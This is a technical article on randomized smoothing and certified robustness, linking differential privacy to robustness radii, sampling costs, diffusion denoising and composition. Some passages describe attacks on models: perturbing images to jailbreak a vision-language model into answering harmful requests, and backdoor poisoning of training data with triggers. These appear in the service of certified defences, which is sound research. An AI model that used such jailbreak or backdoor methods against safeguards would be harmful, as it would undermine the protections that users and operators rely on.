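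In general the leader keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − L/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + L/σ). The leader stays ahead for every attack smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

For 0.9 and 0.1, this is σ(1.28 + 1.28)/2 = 1.28σ. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, which may itself be random. The result also holds when p₁ is only a lower bound on the leader's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's.

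With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The (ε, δ) formula would have certified none of them at that radius, however good the network, because the largest radius it can certify at that noise level is 0.57 × 0.25, or about 0.14.

### Back to privacy

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their analysis "does not involve differential privacy", which was true of the definitions they had in mind. Three months later, Dong and colleagues published another form of differential privacy, based on hypothesis testing, and the exact radius can be derived from it in a few lines.

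Their definition imagines an observer who sees one output of a randomised computation M and has to guess whether the input was x or its neighbour x′. The observer can raise a false alarm, by guessing x′ when the input was x, or miss the change, by guessing x when it was x′. A more cautious observer raises fewer false alarms and misses more changes. For each false-alarm rate s, let T(s) be the lowest miss rate that any guessing rule can reach:

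$$T(s)=\inf\{\text{miss rate}:\ \text{false-alarm rate}\le s\}.$$

M satisfies f-differential privacy, or f-DP, if T(s) ≥ f(s) for every s and every pair of neighbours. The function f is the *trade-off function*. If f(s) = 1 − s, the observer can do no better than guess blindly. For Gaussian noise and inputs up to L apart, the best possible f is

$$G(s)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s)-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right).$$

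At L = σ, for instance, an observer who accepts 10% false alarms misses at least 61% of the changes.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) connects f-DP to classifiers by using the classifier's answer as the observer's guess. For example, the observer can guess that someone altered the image whenever the answer is anything except "stop sign". This rule raises a false alarm on the original image with probability 1 − p₁, and it misses the alteration whenever the answer on the altered image is still "stop sign". f-DP sets a minimum miss rate for each false alarm rate, so the classifier still answers "stop sign" on the altered image with probability at least f(1 − p₁).

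The rule "guess that someone altered the image if the answer is the runner-up" has a false-alarm rate of at most p₂. By the same reasoning the runner-up's new share is at most 1 − f(p₂). So the label is safe if

$$f(1-p_1)\;>\;1-f(p_2).$$

Replacing f with G gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − L/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + L/σ), which is Cohen and colleagues' condition. Solving for L gives their radius. Lyu and colleagues wanted the connection mainly for systems that process an input in several steps, for which privacy theory already has exact composition rules.

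The result also shows where PixelDP lost most of its radius. An (ε, δ) guarantee is a special case of f-DP, with a trade-off function made of straight lines:

$$f_{\varepsilon,\delta}(s)=\max\{0,\;\;1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}s,\;\;e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-s)\}.$$

At s = 1 − p₁ the last expression is e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ), which is PixelDP's floor for the leader. The middle expression gives a much higher floor here, and PixelDP could have had it for free from the same guarantee. For the vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the effect of each repair is easy to work out:

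| | Standard formula for δ | Exact δ |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP's test | 0.39σ | 1.05σ |
| Test with the better floor | 0.54σ | 1.28σ |

With both repairs, plain (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives the exact radius, at ε ≈ 0.82 and δ ≈ 0.27. PixelDP's smaller radius therefore came from how it summarised the noise, not from the privacy approach itself.

The best pair of ε and δ depends on how the votes split. For a 0.99 to 0.01 split, it is ε ≈ 2.7 and δ ≈ 0.35. When a third label takes some of the votes, the leader and the runner-up generally need different pairs. Fixing one pair in advance therefore reduces the certified radius for most images. Using the full privacy profile, which gives δ for every ε, avoids this loss. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies predictions directly from this profile.

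Laplace noise gives a simpler example because it needs no δ. With noise of scale b and an attack of size L in the 1-norm, ε is L/b. "Yield" can grow from 0.1 to at most 0.1e^ε, which stays below one half until ε = ln 5, so the radius is 1.61b. PixelDP's test certifies only up to ε = ½ ln 9, a radius of 1.10b. Li and colleagues get the same radius of 1.61b from Rényi divergence by letting α go to infinity, and they report that no better bound is possible with two labels.

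### Other measures of the gap

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, stated the link between the two fields in its most general form. They call a randomised classifier robust if no permitted change to an input moves its distribution of answers by more than a set amount. If Rényi divergence is used to measure that movement, the condition is the definition of Rényi differential privacy with images in place of databases. The two definitions differ only on inputs that occur with probability zero, because robustness concerns inputs drawn from the data distribution.

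The proof takes one line because the definitions are the same apart from their names. The result is useful for translating between privacy and robustness, but it is a weak certificate because it bounds how far the answers move without determining which label wins. A certifier still needs a calculation like Li and colleagues' for that. Pinot and colleagues also suggest translating in the other direction, by using software built to attack classifiers to test privacy claims.

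Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, turned the choice of measure into a setting. An f-divergence averages a convex function h of the ratio between two distributions, with h(1) = 0:

$$D_h(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\!\left[h\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right)\right].$$

(The "f" in the name is this convex function, written h here. It is unrelated to the trade-off function in f-DP.)

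The certifier first works out how large the divergence between the original and the altered noise can get, for one or more choices of h. Call the limit τ. The next step is to forget the actual attack and allow any distribution within τ of the original noise, which can only make the attacker stronger. The remaining problem has just three unknowns, however many pixels the image has: the new shares q₁, q₂ and q₃ of the leader, the runner-up and everything else. As Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, write it, the certifier solves

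$$\min\;q_1-q_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1+q_2+q_3=1,\;\; D_h(q\,\|\,p)\le\tau,$$

where p holds the original shares, and certifies the label if the minimum is not negative.

The choice of h matters a good deal. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) examines this choice, extending Li and colleagues' work. For a vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a certified radius of 1.01σ. Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, gives 1.05σ, which is larger than the radius from any Rényi order. At 0.99 to 0.01, the best Rényi order gives a larger radius than total variation, 1.91σ compared with 1.32σ.

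The family of *hockey-stick divergences* always gives the exact answer. The hockey-stick divergence for a given ε is the smallest δ that makes the (ε, δ) inequality true for the two distributions, so the whole family is the same as the privacy profile. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) confirms that using all of them gives the best certificate that vote shares allow. They are harder to compute, though, and Dvijotham and colleagues used them only with Gaussian noise. Rényi and Kullback–Leibler divergences are easier to compute for a broad range of other noise distributions.

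The looser measures are still in use because the Neyman–Pearson argument needs the ratio of the two densities at every point, which is simple to find for a single Gaussian but infeasible for some other kinds of noise. Rose and Oprea randomise a training set by drawing a random subset and then adding noise to it, which produces a mixture with an enormous number of components. They bound the divergence of each component and combine the bounds, so they don't have to derive a new test by hand each time the noise or the threat changes.

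### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius R is *black-box tight*, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any change larger than R, some classifier, such as the one with the flat boundary, has the same vote shares on the original image but a different winning label on the altered one. A certifier who sees only the vote shares can't rule out that the model is that classifier.

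Dong and colleagues' framework explains more generally why the trade-off function gives tight bounds. It relies on David Blackwell's theorem that if one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, some random procedure turns the first pair into the second. Here the first pair is the noise around the original and the altered image, the second is the distributions of votes on those two images, and the procedure is a classifier. So for any change in the vote that the trade-off function allows, some classifier produces that change. Bounds based on Rényi divergence or on one (ε, δ) pair also allow changes that no classifier could produce.

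The model in use may still be robust beyond R. For example, a classifier could ignore the image and answer "stop sign" with probability 0.9 and "yield" with probability 0.1. Its vote shares would be the same as before, so its certified radius would still be 1.28σ, but no attack of any size could change the winning label. For a classifier with two labels and a flat boundary, by contrast, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

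Real networks fall somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using only images that it labelled correctly and certified. Altering the images by up to 1.5R changed 17% of the labels, and altering them by up to 2R changed 53%. Many labels therefore stayed the same under this attack well beyond the certified radius. The model is probably less stable than these results suggest, because the attack was simple and optimized a proxy for the real objective. Cohen and colleagues left stronger attacks to others. Sampling error had also made each R somewhat smaller than the exact value.

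*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the certified region without changing the noise by measuring more about the smoothed classifier than its vote shares, such as how quickly the vote changes as the image moves. With a vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the flat-boundary classifier loses 0.18/σ of the vote per unit of movement toward the boundary. If the measured rate is lower than that in every direction, the model can't be the flat-boundary classifier, and its true radius must be larger than 1.28σ.

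## What a certificate costs: samples, input dimension and accuracy

The exact radius is the noise level σ multiplied by a number that depends on the vote shares. To cover larger changes, a certifier can measure the shares more precisely, which takes more runs of the model, or add more noise, which lowers accuracy. If the attacker may change every pixel slightly, the guarantee also shrinks as the number of pixels grows, and for a full-size photograph it is almost nothing.

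### Estimating the vote

Most certifiers follow a procedure from Cohen and colleagues. A small first batch of noisy runs, often 100, picks the label to certify, and a second, larger batch measures how often the model gives that label. Measuring the winner on the same runs that chose it would overstate its share. The certifier then assumes that the runner-up gets every remaining vote, which simplifies the radius to

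$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where p̲ is a lower bound on the leader's share.

The bound usually comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the leader wins x of n runs, p̲ is the smallest share that could have produced x or more wins with a probability above α:

$$\underline{p}=\inf\{\,p:\ \Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\ge x]>\alpha\,\}.$$

By convention α is 0.001, so the bound exceeds the true share with a probability of at most one in a thousand.

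Even if all n runs return the same label, its true share p could be below 1. A label with share p wins all n runs with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With 100 runs, this bound is 0.933, which limits the radius to 1.50σ for any network, however stable. The table shows this maximum radius for larger samples, next to the radius when 90% of the runs agree.

| Noisy runs | All runs agree | 90% of runs agree |
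|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| No sampling error | no limit | 1.28σ |

Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 increases the certified radius by 14% when 90% of the runs agree and by 55% when all of them do. Large samples therefore help mainly on images where the model almost always gives the same answer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) attributes the sharp drop at the end of many published robustness curves to the limit that the number of runs puts on the radius.

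Cohen and colleagues took about 110 seconds to do the standard 100,000 runs for each ImageNet picture on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, the 50,000 pictures in the usual test set would take over 1,500 hours.

### Using fewer runs

A certifier can sometimes use fewer runs without weakening the guarantee by stopping early. Doing this with the Clopper–Pearson bound, by checking it after every run and stopping as soon as it looks good, gives the certifier many chances to accept a bound that is wrong by luck. Voráček replaces it with a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the guarantee holds whenever the certifier stops. In one version, the certifier recomputes the bound only when the number of runs reaches a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2^k runs. These probabilities add up to at most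 α however long the sampling goes on.

Fixing the radius in advance saves runs because the test only has to determine whether the image is safe at that radius. It can stop after a few runs unless the case is borderline. In the ImageNet comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a confidence sequence cut the time per image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, and certified accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point at every radius.

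Voráček also improves the bound itself. A vote count has only n + 1 possible values, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually looser than α requires. Adding one random draw to the calculation makes the failure probability exactly α. In a typical case, with 100 unanimous runs and a mid-range draw, the radius rises only from 1.50σ to 1.55σ.

A model that generates text is far slower than an image classifier, so 100,000 runs per query are impractical. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. They studied LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes a picture and a text prompt. An attacker can alter the picture so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The defence adds noise with σ = 0.5 to the picture, leaves the prompt unchanged, and collects many responses.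 A second language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, labels each response harmful or harmless, and the certificate applies to the majority label.

Their formula approximates the Clopper–Pearson bound by a normal distribution and averages over inputs whose leading share is mostly above 0.7. The fraction of the ideal radius that survives with n runs is about

$$1-\frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

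where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. That gives 46% with 100 runs, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. In the experiment, 100 runs kept about 60% of the radius from 1,000 runs and about half of the radius from 10,000, close to the predicted 55% and 49%. The formula can't hold for a model that never changes its answer, because the ideal radius is then infinite. Seferis and colleagues exclude that case by assumption.

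Certified accuracy falls less than the radius does, and was about 15% lower with 80 to 100 runs than with 10,000. Noisy copies of a picture can also go through the model in parallel. On four A100 graphics cards, 50 runs took about 1.6 seconds, hardly more than one run, while 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. Seferis and colleagues describe the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the radius falling by half. Using fewer samples is still worthwhile for a system that has to answer in seconds.

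The theory allows for Gemma's mistakes. If Gemma mislabels harmful and harmless responses with the same probability e, and the measured share is at least q, the true share is at least (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05 that is 0.94, which is higher than q, so ignoring the errors is safe as long as e is below one half. This result depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. A judge that labelled every harmful response as harmless would produce a unanimous vote for "harmless" whatever the model wrote, and the certificate would hold for the judge's label without showing that the response was harmless.

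In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass, so no noisy runs are needed at query time. They compare its predictions with sampled bounds on a separate set of images, and choose a margin to subtract from the predictions that is large enough to cover most overestimates. Certified accuracy on four image datasets stayed within 0.84 percentage points of sampling with 10,000 runs. Producing the training data takes a lot of computation, so the method uses less in total than plain sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

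But the guarantee is much weaker. The main results allow a failure rate of 25% for both the new method and sampling, whereas the convention is 0.1%. The failure rate is also an average over images from the same source as the calibration set, and an attacker's image does not come from that source. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires inputs from the same source and suggest recalibrating when the inputs change. Recalibrating helps when the camera is replaced, but not when an attacker searches for images on which the second network is overconfident.

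Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method behind the ImageNet timings above, replaces the noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network around the clean image. It takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, with networks that had not trained on noise, sampling certified 8.4% of the images at any radius, while the approximation reported 85.4%. Sampling measures the votes directly, so the gap suggests that the approximation badly overstates them and that its radii are better treated as estimates than as certificates. A linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in the 2-norm, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

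### Many pixels, each changed slightly

A 2-norm radius of 1.0, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, allows each value to change by only two thirds of a step on the usual 256-step scale.

This limit follows from the inequality

$$\|a\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|a\|_\infty ,$$

where d is the number of values and ‖a‖∞ is the largest change to any one of them. A 2-norm radius R therefore gives a maximum-norm radius of R/√d. Here √d is 388, so 1.0 becomes about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than one step, or 0.0039, so the converted certificate covers no altered file at all. Covering one step in every value takes a 2-norm radius of 1.52. Covering a maximum-norm change of 0.1 takes 38.8, and even with 100,000 unanimous runs that would require σ above 10, ten times the full range of the pixel values.

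With Gaussian noise, vote shares alone can't prove a stronger guarantee than this conversion gives. When an attacker changes every value by the same amount, the 2-norm of the change is exactly √d times the maximum norm, and the tightness result from Cohen and colleagues applies to that change too. Any improvement has to come from a different noise or from more information about the model.

In 2020 three groups asked whether a different noise would help, and all found essentially the same barrier. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution at all, provided that it certifies every possible base classifier. They measure attacks in a p-norm with p above 2, where a larger p gives more weight to the largest single change. For 99% of the pixels, the average squared noise must then be at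 least of the order of

$$d^{\,1-2/p}\;\frac{r^{2}(1-g)}{g^{2}},$$

where r is the certified radius and g is the gap between the scores of the two leading labels. In the maximum norm p is infinite, so the squared noise grows in proportion to d and the typical noise in proportion to √d. At p = 2, the exponent is zero.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that when noise is drawn independently for each pixel from a single distribution, no choice of distribution scales much better with the input dimension d than the Gaussian, even for attacks measured in the maximum norm. Greg Yang and colleagues found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that methods that use only vote shares can't reach useful certified accuracy against maximum-norm changes larger than the order of 1/√d.

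These results limit what vote shares can prove about an arbitrary classifier. They don't show that a particular network is easy to attack, and they don't affect certificates in the 2-norm. They also don't apply to a certifier who uses more than the votes, as in the earlier defence that used the network's internal structure to certify 91.6% of MNIST at a maximum-norm size of 0.1. Lyu and colleagues reduce the effect of these limits in another way, with input-dependent masking that hides irrelevant parts of a picture so that the rest needs less noise.

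The growing noise also damages photographs less than the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture remains recognisable under stronger noise. Suppose a picture grows from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, so that d is 16 times larger and the noise has to be four times stronger. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels brings the noise back to its old level, since the mean of 16 independent draws has a quarter of the spread. An attacker who changes every pixel by r still changes every average by r, so the larger picture supports the same maximum-norm radius as the small one. Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the noise will eventually drown the useful information holds only if the added pixels don't repeat what their neighbours show.

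### Noise and accuracy

Larger radii need stronger noise, and accuracy falls quickly as the noise grows. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67% for the network with σ = 0.25 and 44% for the network with σ = 1.0. Both networks were trained on noisy pictures, because a standard classifier yields almost no certificates.

Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a second network, a denoiser, process each noisy copy before it is classified. The certificate still holds because the denoiser uses only the noisy copy, so it counts as post-processing in differential privacy. A bad denoiser can narrow the vote margin or make the wrong label win, but it can't invalidate the radius.

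Their denoisers were not very good, and certified accuracy on ImageNet reached only 33% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised it to 71.1% with two networks that other groups had trained for other purposes: a large image classifier and a diffusion model, which is an image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths.

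A diffusion model sees a picture x at step t in the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where ϵ is standard Gaussian noise and α_t (unrelated to the failure probability α) falls as t grows. Dividing by √α_t leaves x plus noise of variance (1 − α_t)/α_t. The certifier finds the step at which this variance equals σ², multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t, and asks the model for its best guess at the clean picture. The classifier labels that guess. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the radius has to be halved before anyone compares it with other results.

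Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 runs per picture. The table shows certified accuracy at each radius, and the radius 0 column shows accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

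The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. With 10,000 runs, no radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second. Increasing the runs to 100,000 would raise the first ceiling only to 0.95. An operator who needs a radius of 2.0 has to use the noise level in the third row and lose more than a fifth of the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over hundreds of steps and adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better here. The result is blurrier than the full process would give but more faithful, because the full process tends to add details that were never there, sometimes from a different class of object. A single step also takes a fraction of the computation. A later sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5 it raised one classifier's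 accuracy from 64% to 73%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

Invented content also explains why the method does worst at large radii, where the noise is strongest. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, express the problem in one line. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as ϵ̂ when it was really ϵ, the denoised picture is

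$$\hat{x}=x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat{\epsilon}).$$

Any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. The classifier then classifies pictures unlike those it was trained on, which statisticians call covariate shift.

Carlini and colleagues had already improved their CIFAR-10 results by training the classifier further on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues train on denoised pictures that are harder to classify. For each training picture, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the resulting denoised picture. The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its second row gives the best result at each radius from several methods that predate the diffusion approach.

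| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best of the later methods without diffusion | 57% | 45% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no further training (Carlini and colleagues) | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, training on difficult noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

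The last row comes from only 100 test pictures, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The lead at a radius of 0.5 could easily be chance, but the lead at 1.5 is too large for that. Part of the gain comes from training on denoised pictures, whether or not the noise is chosen to be difficult. In the same experiment, ordinary random noise gave 68% at a radius of 0.5, 49% at 1.5 and 22% at 3.0. Searching for difficult noise added about six or seven points at those radii and only one at 2.0.

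*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-Shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) handles the difficult pictures in nearly the opposite way, by training on denoised pictures that still show the right object. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, training the classifier to answer "dog" teaches it something false. The two approaches may be compatible, because a small adjustment to the noise can make a picture harder without changing what it shows. A direct comparison on the same networks would settle whether they are.

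The proof requires the same σ everywhere within the radius. Choosing σ separately for each picture, with little noise for fragile ones and more for the rest, is meant to avoid the trade-off, but it can violate this requirement because an attacker's change to a picture could alter the choice. Lyu and colleagues report that most methods that do this lack a valid proof for that reason, and that an earlier method with a valid one improved certificates only slightly.

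## Guarantees for systems with several steps, and for poisoned training data

The exact radius applies to a system that adds noise to an input once and then classifies it. Some systems use the input several times, for instance to find the important part of a picture before classifying it. Differential privacy's composition rules cover these systems, and for Gaussian noise they give an exact radius for the whole sequence of steps. The same rules can be applied with the training set as a second input, so that certificates also cover attackers who tamper with both a model's training data and the image it later classifies.

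### Adding up several noisy looks

Suppose a system makes two noisy copies of a picture, with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, and an attacker can move the picture by L in the 2-norm. Anyone trying to detect the change would compare how probable the two copies are under the original picture and under the altered one. For one copy, the logarithm of that ratio follows a bell curve with variance L²/σᵢ² and a mean half that size, whose sign depends on which picture was real. The ratios for independent copies multiply, so their logarithms add, and so do the means and variances. Together, k copies reveal exactly as much as one copy with noise

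$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}1/\sigma_i^{2}}},$$

and the certified radius is the single-step formula with σ_eff in place of σ. Two copies with equal noise σ give an effective noise of 0.71σ, so the second copy costs 29% of the radius. With Laplace noise and simple addition of the two values of ε, it would cost half.

The idea of composing certificates is older than this formula. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) added noise to both the input and a hidden layer, and combined the two guarantees with the standard composition theorem.

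The second step may also depend on the result of the first. For example, the first noisy copy might lead the system to crop the picture to its left half. The attacker's change to the picture changes the contents of any crop the system could pick by at most L, so the second step adds at most L²/σ₂² to the variance, whatever the first step produced. The attacker can influence the choice of crop only through the first noisy copy, and the first term already accounts for that influence.

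Lyu and colleagues show that this freedom does not reduce the certified radius. If a system averages k ordinary noisy copies, weighting each in proportion to 1/σᵢ², the average is a single copy with noise of exactly σ_eff. A system that adapts between steps therefore gets the same radius, for the same vote, as one that uses its whole noise budget at once. This result requires each choice to use only earlier noisy results, which rules out methods that pick the noise level based on the clean picture.

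### Using the first look to choose a mask

Lyu and colleagues built a two-step version of their method, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, for attackers who may change every pixel slightly. Ordinary smoothing does worst against these attackers. The system first adds noise to the picture, and a small network uses this noisy copy to give every pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the original picture by these weights, adds fresh noise, and passes a weighted average of the two noisy copies to the classifier.

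The gain comes from needing less noise in the second step. If an attacker can change each of d values by at most r, the unmasked picture can change by up to r√d in the 2-norm. After masking, it can change by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the 2-norm of the weights, so the noise can shrink in the same proportion. For example, a mask that keeps a quarter of the picture halves the noise on the part it keeps. Masking doesn't allow this reduction if the attacker's limit is on the 2-norm of the whole change, because the attacker could make the entire change in the visible pixels.

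To test the method, Lyu and colleagues pasted 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 pictures onto larger photographs unrelated to the label. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures with a total noise level of σ = 1.0, which the adaptive system divides equally between its two steps.

| Width of the whole picture | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 48.0% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 33.8% |
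| Better of two other non-adaptive methods | 47.3% | 45.1% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| Adaptive Randomized Smoothing | 49.3% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% |

The results can be compared fairly within a column but not along a row, because at a fixed σ the maximum-norm radius for a given vote is a third as large at width 96 as at width 32. The adaptive system's rising accuracy therefore doesn't mean that larger pictures are easier to protect. A 32-pixel picture needs noise of only 0.33 to match the radius of the 96-pixel one, and the system already scored 64% at width 32 with σ = 0.5. Masking recovers only part of the loss caused by the background, because the first step still needs noise for the full picture.

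The improvement was largest on face photographs from the CelebA collection. The task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open, and the photographs were randomly cropped, so the relevant area was small and its position varied. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. That radius is just over one step on the 256-step scale of pixel values, so these certificates cover changes that an image file can store.

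On ordinary ImageNet images the gains were small. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.005 rose from 21.7% to 23.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The method therefore seems most useful when the answer depends on a small part of the input that the method can still locate in a noisy copy. It also roughly doubles the computing time, from 12 to 26 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image.

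### Many steps with a diffusion model

The rule for Gaussian steps requires the noise levels to be set in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement and applied the method to a diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues had used the entire noise budget on one noisy copy of the picture, which a diffusion model then cleaned up. The newer system starts from pure noise and builds the picture in 20 steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the clean picture, and the system shifts that estimate part of the way toward the real picture and adds fresh noise. Each shift therefore acts as a noisy measurement of the real picture.

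The diffusion model sets each pixel's noise level during the process, so the total privacy loss can't be calculated beforehand. A *privacy filter* instead limits the total to a budget, which the designer sets at 1/σ² for every pixel. Before each step, the filter calculates how much of the budget the next look at the real picture would use. If too little remains, the system stops using the real picture. The certificate is then the usual one for noise σ, regardless of how the steps turned out.

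The pseudocode for this filter starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1. At σ = 2, a program that followed the pseudocode would have an effective noise of only 1.41, and its radii would be 41% too large. This may be a misprint, but any reimplementation should use 1/σ².

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet pictures and counted the correct predictions on which the certifier did not abstain.

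| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy, one denoising step (Carlini and colleagues) | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, many denoising steps and five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive steps, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The adaptive system beats DensePure, an earlier method, by three pictures at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0, differences that could easily be chance. It beats a single denoising step by more at both noise levels. The experiment shows that a long adaptive process can keep its accuracy under a composed guarantee, but it does not yet show that adapting beats the best alternative.

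### Training data as a second input

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that teach the model to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and later adds the trigger to a test image. A certificate that covers only changes to the test image is computed for a fixed, already trained model, so it can't rule out this attack.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and prediction as two steps of one randomised computation. The first step draws a model from a random training procedure, and the second adds noise to the test image. Each input is a pair consisting of a training set and a test image. Two inputs are neighbours if their training sets differ by up to R changed records and their test images are at most L apart. The classifier outputs the most frequent label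 across many models and noisy images.

Training and test noise usually have different shapes, so the short formula for Gaussian steps doesn't apply. f-differential privacy describes the combination exactly but rarely gives a formula for it. The framework therefore calculates the combination numerically, in four stages:

1. For each step, find a *dominating pair*: two simple distributions P and Q that are at least as far apart, at every ε, as the step's outputs on any two neighbouring inputs. For Gaussian noise on the test image, these are two bell curves L apart.
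2. Put the distribution of log(P/Q), the *privacy loss*, on a grid, with rounding that can only weaken the certificate.
3. Combine the steps. Their privacy losses add, so the distribution of the total is a convolution, which standard privacy software can compute.
4. Convert the total into a privacy profile, the smallest δ for each ε.

The certificate then follows from the profile. If p₁ is a lower bound on the leader's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the label is safe when

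$$\min_i\left[\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta_i(\varepsilon)\bigr)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta_i(\varepsilon)\bigr)\right]>1 .$$

The first maximum is the lowest share to which the attacker can push the leader. It is PixelDP's lower bound with the best ε for this vote, which may be negative. The second maximum is one minus the highest share the runner-up can reach. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when the leader's lowest share is above the runner-up's highest share.

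The index i runs over different kinds of tampering. An attacker who adds or removes a total of 100 records could add anywhere from 0 to 100 and remove the rest, which makes 101 cases. The framework checks each case separately, because a single profile covering all of them would describe an attacker stronger than any real one. The amount of computation therefore grows with R.

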